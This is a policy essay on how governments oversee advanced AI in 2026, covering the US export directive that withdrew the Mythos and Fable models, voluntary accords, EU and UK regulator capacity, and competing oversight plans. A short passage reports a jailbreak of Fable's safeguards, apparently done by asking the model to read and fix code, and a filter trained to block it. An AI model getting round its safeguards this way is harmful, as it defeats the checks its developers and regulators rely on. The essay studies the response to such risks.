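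In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) argues that members of Congress now depend on the industry for information. Moran reports that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members, which works out to more than 350 lobbyists. Moran, who writes for a group that campaigns against corporate influence on government, wants Congress to revive the office.

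He doesn't mention members' complaints that the office's studies took too long, often more than a year. Studies that slow would struggle to keep up with models that developers replace every few months. He also leaves out the science and technology team that GAO set up in 2019, which does some of the same work. Still, a legislature that cannot judge technical claims will find it harder to write a statute, and the lack of a statute shaped most of what happened next.

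### The June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and said its hacking ability made it too dangerous for general release. In response, officials drafted an executive order that would have required a government review of advanced models 90 days before release. On 21 May Trump cancelled the signing ceremony, saying the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology", according to The Next Web.

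He signed a weaker order on 2 June. It set up a process in four steps:

1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and a threshold score, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains.
2. The director of the NSA alone decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models", according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*.
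3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They can include companies that run critical infrastructure, which then have time to fix their defences before the public gets the model.

Section 3(c) of the order states that it does not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models (quoted by the law firm Arnold & Porter, 2026).

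The order put the Treasury in charge of developing a test of AI models' hacking skill, and gave CISA part of the job a year after the agency lost a third of its staff. The test also covers only one danger. A model that passes it may still give bad medical advice, so the result would not help the FDA.

### Two models withdrawn

On Friday 12 June, ten days after the order, Anthropic received an export control directive. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of the same model with stronger safeguards, to the public three days earlier. The company switched off both models for all customers because it could not otherwise be sure of complying.

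The government did not publish the directive or its reasons. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak), but had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including one of OpenAI's, could do the same. It said applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and outsiders cannot check its account against the government's.

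The directive's likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department often uses this power to stop sales of chips and chipmaking machines to particular Chinese buyers. It had never used it on anything like this scale, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known use of its kind.

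The government relaxed the ban in stages. In late June, Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter described by Fortune (2026) that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access. Anthropic trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Researchers from the testing centre, then still called CAISI, tested the filter. Lutnick's department then lifted the controls, and on 1 July Anthropic restored access to Fable worldwide.

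*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in return to let federal officials test its future models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

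In early August officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but they did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders still did not know in October, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing a model with foreign governments. The last point matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch.

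### Is this licensing?

The order says that no developer needs a licence, but Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government has the main elements of a licensing system anyway. Officials decide what standard a model must meet, who gets early access and when it can be released to the public. Companies that decline to take part know what happened to Anthropic. Congress never explicitly granted this authority, and because the rules are secret, a president could use them to favour a friendly company or punish a hostile one.

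Conner's think tank is allied with the Democrats, but he says experts from across the political spectrum agree with the description. Law professors have made similar criticisms of the method. A few days before the directive, Heath (2026) argued in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the June order relied on broad executive discretion and avoided ordinary rulemaking. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute.

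The argument that licensing exists in practice rests mainly on just two models in one month. Developers have released many models since, but the framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether those releases needed approval. Still, Conner needs only a few examples to show that the threat is real. Anthropic lost its best product for nineteen days, and because it was preparing to sell shares, it could not easily risk that again.

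The argument for improvised powers is speed. The export directive took effect within hours, far faster than even OSHA's emergency standards. If a model could help attackers break into power stations, a government that waited for Congress would act too late. Conner himself accepts that the executive branch may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might also have restricted Mythos. Even Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair legal process.

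Most critics and defenders would give the government some power to stop a release, but they disagree over who should control it. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) praises the June order as a foundation for a workable system but faults it for being voluntary.

Companies are among those harmed when governments act quickly, because they cannot plan around rules they have not seen. By late June some people in the industry wanted a return to regulation like former President Joe Biden's, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). The wartime price freeze was crude too, but officials published it and later replaced it with better rules, whereas the export directive had produced no published rule by December.

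Case-by-case decisions may be less of a problem for AI than they were for natural gas, because only a few companies build the most advanced models and officials could in principle examine each release. That would change if the threshold for review stayed fixed while cheaper models reached it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The White House was considering whether to give them legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

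Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", but by early November his administration had not said how it would check that the companies kept their promises. The first deadlines came in December, after officials met the six companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have to set up internal safety teams by the same date. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also set a January date for board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

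The auditors will be in place a month before the standards they are supposed to audit against. This could work if the auditors help write the standards or spend January learning how each company operates. It could also lead each company to pick an auditor who shares its idea of safety.

The accord requires little work from the government's own staff, which suits a testing centre with $10 million in funding. But someone in government still has to read the audits and know enough to recognise a weak one. Checking was also the slow part of the SBA's pandemic lending.

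### Europe's law and its timetable

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, provides published rules, fines and a right of appeal to courts, which is most of what American critics want. But the EU has struggled to get enough staff and technical standards to apply the law.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. National authorities oversee most "high-risk" systems, which include software that ranks job applicants or marks exams. Developers of most high-risk systems check their own compliance, so regulators do not have to approve each product before it goes on sale.

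*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines whether these bodies could handle AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140. Only two of its six units would enforce the rules on agents. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models thought the safety unit alone needed 100 people and the whole team applying the AI Act needed 200.

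For comparison, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has 30 staff and studies little except the risks from agents, which are one part of the AI Office's job.

Pay makes hiring harder. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base salaries for technical staff, converted to dollars.

| Employer | Base salary for technical roles |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000 to $175,000 |
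| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, with some above $724,000 |

The table somewhat overstates the AI Office's disadvantage, since EU officials pay no national income tax on their salaries and many get an allowance for living abroad. The company figures come partly from salaries that employees report on websites. The British institute pays its technical staff more than the AI Office does, though less than the companies do, so governments have some room to compete on pay.

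Slow recruitment has also left posts empty, including some in leadership. The Commission has strict hiring rules and tries to balance staff numbers across countries. It is unclear where the AI Office will get the computing power to run its tests, whereas the British institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

The national authorities are further behind. Governments should have named them by August 2025, but Gardhouse and colleagues found many countries still settling their structure and staffing in 2026. Germany's draft law proposed 100 posts for its national body. Brussels and the member states are trying to hire the same specialists, which makes the shortage worse.

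In June 2026 EU governments gave final approval to delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI inside products already covered by safety rules, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Governments described the change as simplification, but Gardhouse and colleagues identify late technical standards as a key reason. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, and companies were waiting for the standards to explain how to measure accuracy. The standards bodies, whose members come mostly from industry, now expect to finish in the last quarter of 2026.

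Delay was probably better than enforcing rules that companies could not interpret, a problem that makers of COVID-19 tests faced when the FDA kept changing its templates. But the postponement came only about five weeks before the first deadline, so careful companies had already spent money preparing for it. Finished standards may also not settle which systems the rules cover. Experts who reviewed 106 uses of AI could not firmly classify nearly 40 percent of them, and each unclear case could become a request to an authority that is still hiring.

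### Britain's existing regulators

Britain chose not to create an AI regulator. In a 2023 white paper the government set out five principles, such as safety and fairness, and asked existing regulators to apply them within their own sectors. In February 2024 it gave them £10 million to build their expertise and asked the main ones to publish their plans by the end of April.

If a dozen regulators had shared the £10 million equally, each would have received about £830,000, enough to employ perhaps ten specialists for a year. A parliamentary committee called the £10 million clearly insufficient. The AI Security Institute's budget is about $80 million a year, eight times CAISSI's. Britain therefore put far more money into testing models centrally than into helping its regulators judge what those models do in a hospital or a bank.

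Four regulators, covering competition, communications, data protection and finance, founded the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum to coordinate their work. In 2024 the forum opened a trial service in which a company could get one joint answer to a question that crossed the regulators' boundaries. This is a low-cost way to deal with systems that fit no single regulator, but the forum does not include the medicines regulator, and it cannot overrule its members.

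Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the best-resourced public teams testing AI models, but it is not a regulator. It tests models with the agreement of developers and cannot stop a release. In 2024 the government promised a law on the most powerful models, then postponed it, so Britain still has no specific power to act on what the institute finds.

### The American states

Several American states have acted while Congress has not. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to state officials. An Illinois law will soon require these developers to hire independent auditors, and California will begin approving and overseeing organisations that check AI risks, as Ramzanali and Lenhart note.

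These state laws are narrow and apply to only a few companies. They matter for oversight capacity because no general federal law requires developers to report incidents, so California officials may learn of a failure before CAISI does. But the states have few AI specialists, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

### Who does the testing, and who settles disputes

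In the United States, CAISSI and the NSA test advanced models for the whole federal government. The NSA's results are classified, so most staff at the FDA or the road safety agency could not read them even if they were relevant. CAISSI could share more, but in November it had no permanent head and was not publishing. Many agencies depend on its tests, so giving the FDA more reviewers would not help with questions that only CAISSI can answer.

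CAISSI has begun to use contractors. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test that Scale AI developed with the centre so that government agencies can judge a model's risks in chemistry. Sharing one test saves each agency from building its own. But Meta, whose models agencies would want to test, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025.

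The shortage is also international. The British institute tested Fable alongside the American government and several private groups, and all of them recruit from the same few hundred people as the companies whose models they test. If several developers released powerful models in the same month, no country would have evaluators to spare.

No one below the president has clear authority to settle disputes within the US government. In October, a few days after meeting the heads of the AI companies, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three others, including Scott Kupor, who took over the federal personnel office in 2025. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence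 Force*). Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body, according to Daws (2026), *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

The lack of a statute may not prevent the arrangement from working, since James Byrnes's wartime office also rested on an executive order. But that order bound the other agencies, and Byrnes had no department of his own to run. Clayton, by contrast, is responsible for the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, whose director decides which models the framework covers.

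Federal agencies took conflicting actions in 2026. In February the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos, and two weeks later the government added federal agencies to the list of customers allowed to use it.

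In the European Union, which office oversees an AI agent depends on who built the agent and the general-purpose model it runs on. Suppose a hospital uses an agent to sort patients by urgency. If one company made both the agent and the model, the AI Office oversees both. If a small firm built the agent on another company's model, the national authority oversees the agent and the AI Office oversees the model. If the agent then harms a patient, each office may hold only part of the evidence, and the firm and the hospital may not know whether the model, the software around it or the way staff used it was at fault.

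## Plans for overseeing AI when many sectors change together

Most people who want better AI oversight support several changes together. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British members of Parliament, lists ten gaps in Britain's AI oversight, including the lack of any power to halt a model's release. It recommends five kinds of action, from targeted laws to an international convention, because none would be enough alone. Governments could also combine most of the plans below, but each relies on different people and could fail in different ways.

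### Existing regulators with a coordinator

The Trump administration wants to leave AI to the agencies that already regulate each field. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* (2026) asks Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". Under this plan, the FDA would judge an AI that prescribes medicine, bank supervisors would judge one that approves loans, and industry would lead in writing technical standards.

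Many other governments do this in part. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that about a quarter of those jurisdictions' AI rules and policies are part of the regulation of a particular field, such as finance or health. Chile's consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but according to an expert the researchers interviewed, chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. The agency had the advantage of already dealing with those companies, so a recommendation was enough.

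These plans are weakest where one AI system falls under several regulators. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* describes how a single AI agent can be subject to data protection, consumer, financial and online safety rules at the same time. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, Computer Weekly reports, and in February 2026 several of them warned Parliament that they could fall behind without more coordination and money. The chair of the equality regulator said resources were the greatest hurdle. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI" in Britain, and called for a new regulator.

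Supporters of the sector plan can answer that the coordinator needs more authority and that a new regulator is unnecessary. James Byrnes's wartime office had a staff of ten but settled disputes between much larger agencies, because Roosevelt would not hear appeals. Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, by contrast, cannot overrule its members. But a stronger coordinator would only settle who does what, and would not give 13 regulators the specialists they all need. The plan therefore suits a world in which AI reaches one sector after another, which is roughly what business surveys show so far.

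### One expert agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create one agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and personal data. They argue that the United States has built up "regulatory debt" by stretching laws that Congress wrote for other industries, and that each new workaround makes the next problem harder to solve.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes something narrower. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which he published two days before the government forced his company to withdraw its models, takes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his example. The FAA certifies aircraft before they may carry passengers. His plan has four main parts:

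1. A qualified outside body would test every model whose developer used more than a set amount of computing power. The body could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.
2. It would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.
3. The government could block a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk, but only on those four grounds and with protection against political favouritism.
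4. Developers would have to guard their models against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

The power to block releases is the main difference from the plan OpenAI published eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that OpenAI's evaluator could not stop a release.

Creating an agency takes time and people. In 1973 Simon's energy office issued its main rules within six weeks, but it borrowed staff from other agencies to do so. The Department of Energy was still merging its inherited staffs when Iranian oil exports stopped. A new AI agency would probably recruit from the FDA and the federal testing centre, leaving them weaker for a year or two. Amodei's version of the agency should avoid the kind of backlog that overwhelmed the Federal Power Commission, because it would cover a few developers rather than thousands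 of gas producers.

A newer problem is the agency's independence. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from being fired by the president. According to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), the ruling exempts only the Federal Reserve. A president could therefore fire an AI regulator for blocking a friendly company's model. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standard-setters and auditors to a regulator that the White House controls.

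This is a strong argument against expecting independence, but a weaker one against passing a law. The president has already used export controls to withdraw two models without publishing reasons. A statute that listed the permitted grounds for withdrawing a model and let companies appeal to a court would restrain him more than the present arrangement does, even if he could dismiss the official who administered it.

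### A few control points

A single model may be used in hospitals, banks and schools, so checking it once at the developer could mean that each sector's regulator doesn't have to. The Controlled Materials Plan similarly allocated three metals and left the details of each weapon to others. Proposals for AI usually focus on the leading developers and the computing power they use, because training a large model takes so many scarce chips that a company can hardly hide it.

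The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10²⁶.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains how a threshold based on training compute could fail. In pretraining, a model learns from an enormous collection of text. For several years, more pretraining reliably produced a more capable model, so officials could roughly predict what a model could do from the computing power used to train it. Developers then found that they could also improve a model by letting it use more computing power on each answer. A threshold that counts only training would miss that improvement.

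Fixed computing thresholds also miss dangerous models as developers become more efficient. If they need ten times less computing power each year for the same performance, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a year and 10²⁴ in two. It will then be well below the European threshold but just as dangerous. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a fixed threshold also gradually catches small firms that cannot afford to comply, because one year's leading models soon become ordinary.

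Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, with rules covering its security, its internal practices and the models it never sells. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes defining a leading model by its test scores and updating the tests regularly. Either approach would stay useful longer than a threshold set at a fixed number of computing operations.

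Neither deals well with models that anyone can download. The British business committee warns that Chinese developers are releasing more of these models, which are hard to control once released, and that most leading developers are outside Britain's reach. A British hospital can run a model whose developer has never dealt with a British official, whereas nobody in 1943 could build a tank without steel. A control point would still catch the newest and most dangerous capabilities first, which may give other regulators some warning.

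### Surge capacity

The title of Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* suggests that officials were improvising when they forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. Preparing for the next such episode would require reserve staff, powers that leaders can switch on for a limited time, and drills.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, proposes two ways to staff a permanent testing body. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer and Tabassi advised NIST on AI. The government would pay for students' degrees in return for public service, as intelligence agencies do, and borrow engineers from AI companies to build shared testing equipment. The body's former staff could also form a reserve. Engineers on loan would be less useful in an emergency caused by their own employer's model.

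Reserves tend to shrink in quiet years. Congress never paid to replace the masks that the national stockpile gave out in 2009, and unemployment offices lost funding when jobs were plentiful. A reserve is easier to defend if its members do useful work between emergencies, such as clearing ordinary backlogs, and occasionally practise with the agency they would join. The 250 supervisors who went to Dallas in 1986 were useful immediately because they already did the same job elsewhere.

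The nearest model for an AI regulator's powers is the supervision of the whole financial system that governments strengthened after 2008. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes adapting it into an early-warning and response system for advanced AI, with duties that grow with a model's capability. The paper also treats the regulator as a possible danger, which it says most proposals ignore. For example, a government that can halt a model's release in an emergency could falsely declare one.

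End dates are the usual protection against temporary measures lasting too long, but the record suggests they need conditions. Congress meant the oil controls of 1973 to be temporary, and they lasted until 1981. The FDA let companies sell unreviewed tests for a year after its officials had begun to doubt the policy, because nothing required them to reconsider it. A statute could let officials delay a model's release for 30 days, require them to publish their reasons, and end the power unless a court or Congress renewed it.

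Drills are cheap, but they are worth holding only if someone acts on the results. Britain's 2016 pandemic exercise exposed serious weaknesses that officials still had not fixed four years later. A useful AI drill would have several agencies request the same testers on the same day.

### Class decisions and published triage

Amodei worries more about regulators delaying useful products than about them missing the products' dangers, except when the product is AI itself. A new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the FDA's process or its European equivalent. He expects AI to produce so many drug candidates that they will "jam or overload this system".

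His remedy is to have agencies decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods in place of slow experiments. A model might predict whether a drug is toxic, which would avoid testing it on several animal species, or help choose the dose, so that fewer patients received the wrong one. One decision on a method would then cover every company that used it.

Class decisions can be fast, but much depends on their wording. The price freeze of 1942 reached almost every shop at once, whereas the FDA's umbrella authorisation for antibody tests did not cover a single test.

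Mistakes also spread further. If an agency accepted a toxicity model that missed one kind of liver damage, every drug that relied on the model would be suspect. Amodei's proposal partly addresses this risk, because he wants agencies to set the standard of proof in advance and accept only methods that meet it. An agency could also keep running some animal tests to check the predictions. Amodei's company sells AI to drug developers, so he is not a neutral judge of how soon the methods will be ready.

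An agency needs almost no resources to publish the order in which it will take cases. The FDA took five months to publish its priorities for COVID-19 tests, while some developers waited for reviews that never came. Careless firms can use a published list to see which cases will get little attention, but an agency can reduce that risk by also examining a few low-priority cases at random.

### Private auditors and self-regulation

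The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that polices American securities brokers. The brokers pay for it, and the SEC oversees it. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a similar body for AI, which would work like this:

1. The body would choose the tests and scores that make a model "frontier-class", and revise them perhaps every three months.
2. Developers would voluntarily hand over such models for review up to 30 days before release.
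3. The body would test them for skills in hacking and biology and for signs of deception, working with federal agencies and national laboratories on matters of national security.
4. Once the tests had proved reliable, no developer could sell a frontier model in the United States without passing them.

Companies would pay most of the body's costs, so it could offer higher salaries than governments can. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. By the end of September, the administration had settled for voluntary promises. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers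 reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took this to mean that the country would stick with self-regulation.

Ball proposes that the government authorise and oversee several private certifiers. Developers could choose one or stay out. Those that joined and met a higher standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users did with their models. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and he wants different methods to compete.

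Critics reply that FINRA works because it enforces laws that Congress passed and the SEC can overrule it. AI has neither the laws nor an equivalent of the SEC. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...*, accepts a small role for self-regulation, but only within public oversight. Ramzanali and Lenhart add that the campaign group Better Markets found "little evidence" that FINRA polices brokers adequately even under SEC oversight.

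The other difficulty is that overseers can profit from approving what they check. Before 2008, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the agencies gave high ratings to bonds that later failed. Banks had a similar incentive to approve relief loans in the pandemic. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, although her own firm sells AI audits.

Nguyen and colleagues have the most detailed plan. AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment but contribute nothing to writing safety standards, and public-interest institutions would run the tests. Contracts would tie several years of funding to access to the models, including those used only inside the companies, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. This would remove much of the conflict of interest, but it would also make the plan much less attractive, because someone other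 than the industry has to pay for the standards, and the government has so far given its own testing centre $10 million.

### AI tools for regulators

If AI gives regulators much more work, they could use AI to do it. Caputo makes the fullest case for this in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. He starts from what he calls a trap. Complicated problems need expert agencies, but judges, legislators and the public cannot easily follow what experts do. Courts and Congress have responded by demanding more records, reasons and consultation, and the accumulated demands slow agencies down. One agency recently took three years to change one number in an air pollution standard, a process that involved 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation.

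Caputo argues that AI could summarise the comments for officials and let a judge question the whole record, so that outsiders could follow complicated decisions without forcing agencies to simplify them. He would add three legal devices:

- A dossier for each AI system, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions.
- A rule on when an update changes a system so much that the agency must consult the public again.
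- A promise that courts will defer to an agency that has properly audited its tools for accuracy and fairness.

The promise of deference does the most to loosen the procedural limits. An agency can audit a system once and rely on that audit for thousands of decisions, so the work of oversight grows more slowly than the number of cases.

The economist James Broughel thinks the limits are elsewhere. His *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) replies to a shorter essay in which Caputo made a similar case. Broughel argues that officials often make up their minds before the public process starts, so better tools may only produce better-looking justifications. He also expects AI to spoil the information agencies receive. Writing a technical comment used to take money and knowledge, which showed that the sender had something at stake. Once anybody can produce one for free, officials may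 discount them all, and knowledgeable people will stop writing. That would be a loss, because nearly all of the 52 program offices GAO surveyed said comments had led to at least some substantive changes in their rules.

In a reply published with Broughel's article, Caputo accepts that agencies need the right incentives. He thinks AI could help create them, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to check agencies' reasoning for themselves.

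The earlier episodes suggest that an agency's capacity and its leaders' willingness to act both matter. Patent examiners made better decisions when they had more time, even though their incentives had not changed. But the Federal Power Commission left a labour-saving power unused for at least eighteen years, and faster staff would not have changed that. AI tools will probably help most at agencies whose leaders already want to decide cases well and quickly.

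Regulators have published more about how much they use AI than about how well it works. US agencies listed 3,611 uses in their latest inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority regulates the conduct of about 35,500 firms and is preparing to supervise some 60,000 more businesses for money laundering. The authority's head said in June that it was exploring AI agents as a "first responder" to help monitor markets, drawing on a billion rows of data a day. *UK regulators expand generative AI use in oversight* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that four British regulators are moving from trials to regular use of AI.

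These figures measure activity, not how many hours the tools saved or how many cases they got wrong. A better test would give similar cases to staff with and without the tool and compare their decisions, much as Frakes and Wasserman compared examiners with more and less time. California's unemployment office showed the need for such tests when most of the claims it froze as suspicious turned out to be legitimate.

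### Slowing development

Hassabis would let his proposed body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger grew serious enough. The slowdown is meant to give researchers time to understand the technology. It might also make shocks arrive one after another instead of all at once.

The closest precedent for a slowdown is the cut in military orders at the end of 1942, which may have helped the war economy more than any method of allocating metal. But a slowdown would have to be long to help much. In the worked example, the agency has 720 extra cases and can decide 40 of them a month. If the cases arrive over six months instead of three, total delay falls by only 20 percent. It falls by 60 percent if they arrive over twelve months, and the agency avoids a backlog only if they arrive over eighteen.

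Slowing the release of new models would also leave regulators with much of their work, because companies are still finding uses for existing models, and those uses would keep producing patent applications, medical products and legal filings. If developers kept working in private and released everything after a pause, regulators would face the same surge later. A slowdown in one country might just move the lead to another, although *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* suggests that common minimum standards in the United States, the European Union and one other large jurisdiction would deter much of this.

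A more modest version looks practical. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI kept their attacks on current encryption secret so that organisations could replace the encryption before the methods became public. This slowed the spread of one dangerous discovery without slowing research, and it was possible because only two companies were involved.

### Three plans and the 600-case backlog

We can also use the worked example to compare plans. The agency in the example can decide 100 cases a month, and four shocks at once leave it with 600 cases waiting and 5,400 case-months of delay.

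Suppose the agency tries one of three plans:

- **Reserve staff** decide 50 extra cases a month until the backlog is gone.
- **A class decision** settles all the shock cases, including those already waiting, except where a firm asks for an exception. Each request takes as long as an ordinary case.
- **AI tools** let the usual staff decide 25 percent more cases without more mistakes.

| Plan | If it goes well | Delay (case-months) | If it goes badly | Delay (case-months) |
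|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve staff | Ready on the first day | 1,800 | Ready after six months | 3,800 |
| Class decision | In force after two months, and a quarter of firms ask for exceptions | 975 | In force after six months, and half ask | 4,140 |
| AI tools | In use from the first day | 2,910 | Companies also use AI, and file 25 percent more of everything | 6,750 |

When it comes early, the class decision removes the most delay, 82 percent, because it removes the case-by-case work. It loses most of its value if it comes late, because after six months the staff have already decided two thirds of the shock cases one by one. If the class decision and the reserve were both ready on the first day, the class decision would do better unless more than about six in ten firms asked for exceptions.

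Two months is fast for a rule. The wartime price office took three months to issue its freeze after Congress gave it firm legal powers, and regulators took almost five years to set the first area price for natural gas. Officials could probably issue a rule in two months only if they had drafted most of it beforehand.

AI tools that let the agency make 25 percent more decisions cut total delay by 46 percent, because they add 25 decisions a month to a spare capacity of only 40. But if companies use the same tools to file 25 percent more applications, the backlog ends up larger than if neither side used AI. Broughel's worry about comments that are easy to produce also applies to applications.

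The plans work better together. If half the firms ask for exceptions to a rule that takes two months, the delay totals 1,960 case-months with the usual staff and 740 if the reserve is there from the first day. The reserve could then work on the exceptions, which are likely to be the hardest cases.

None of these figures measures wrong decisions. An agency could cut its delay to zero by approving everything, and a hurried rule or an unreliable AI tool could lead it to approve some things it should reject.

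### Where the earlier episodes are a poor guide

During the Second World War, the government was the main buyer of the goods it controlled. It could tell a shipyard how to use its steel because it was paying for the ship. AI companies sell to millions of customers, and most of these companies do not need federal contracts. The wartime record is therefore a weak argument for control points, because officials would have to force AI companies to do what war contractors did for profit.

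AI has no unit comparable to the barrel, which let energy officials count fuel, though they often counted badly. Officials can measure computing power, but it is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. Nguyen and colleagues point out that models become too capable for existing tests, that published results seldom state their uncertainty, and that a certificate may describe a model the developer has since changed. The worked example also lacks a good unit because it counts all cases equally, even though one application might be for another program that reads X-rays and the next for an AI that replaces the doctor.

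In March 2020 everybody could see the hospitals filling up, and Congress passed its main relief law within weeks. People still disagree about how dangerous AI is, even those who build it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes leading AI executives agreeing that the most powerful models threaten national security, but disagreeing over whether the government should have the final say on releasing them. Money and emergency powers may therefore arrive only after something has gone badly wrong. The danger can also be hard to see, as in December 2026, when most bank supervisors were ordering an urgent switch without knowing which methods were weak.

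The earlier emergencies also ended, so officials could plan to return borrowed staff and let temporary rules expire. Factories went back to making cars, the embargo was lifted, and the health department declared the pandemic emergency over in May 2023. Nobody expects AI to stop changing on a given date. Reserve staff called up to deal with AI may therefore never return to their regular jobs, and temporary powers need a fixed review date because no event will end them.
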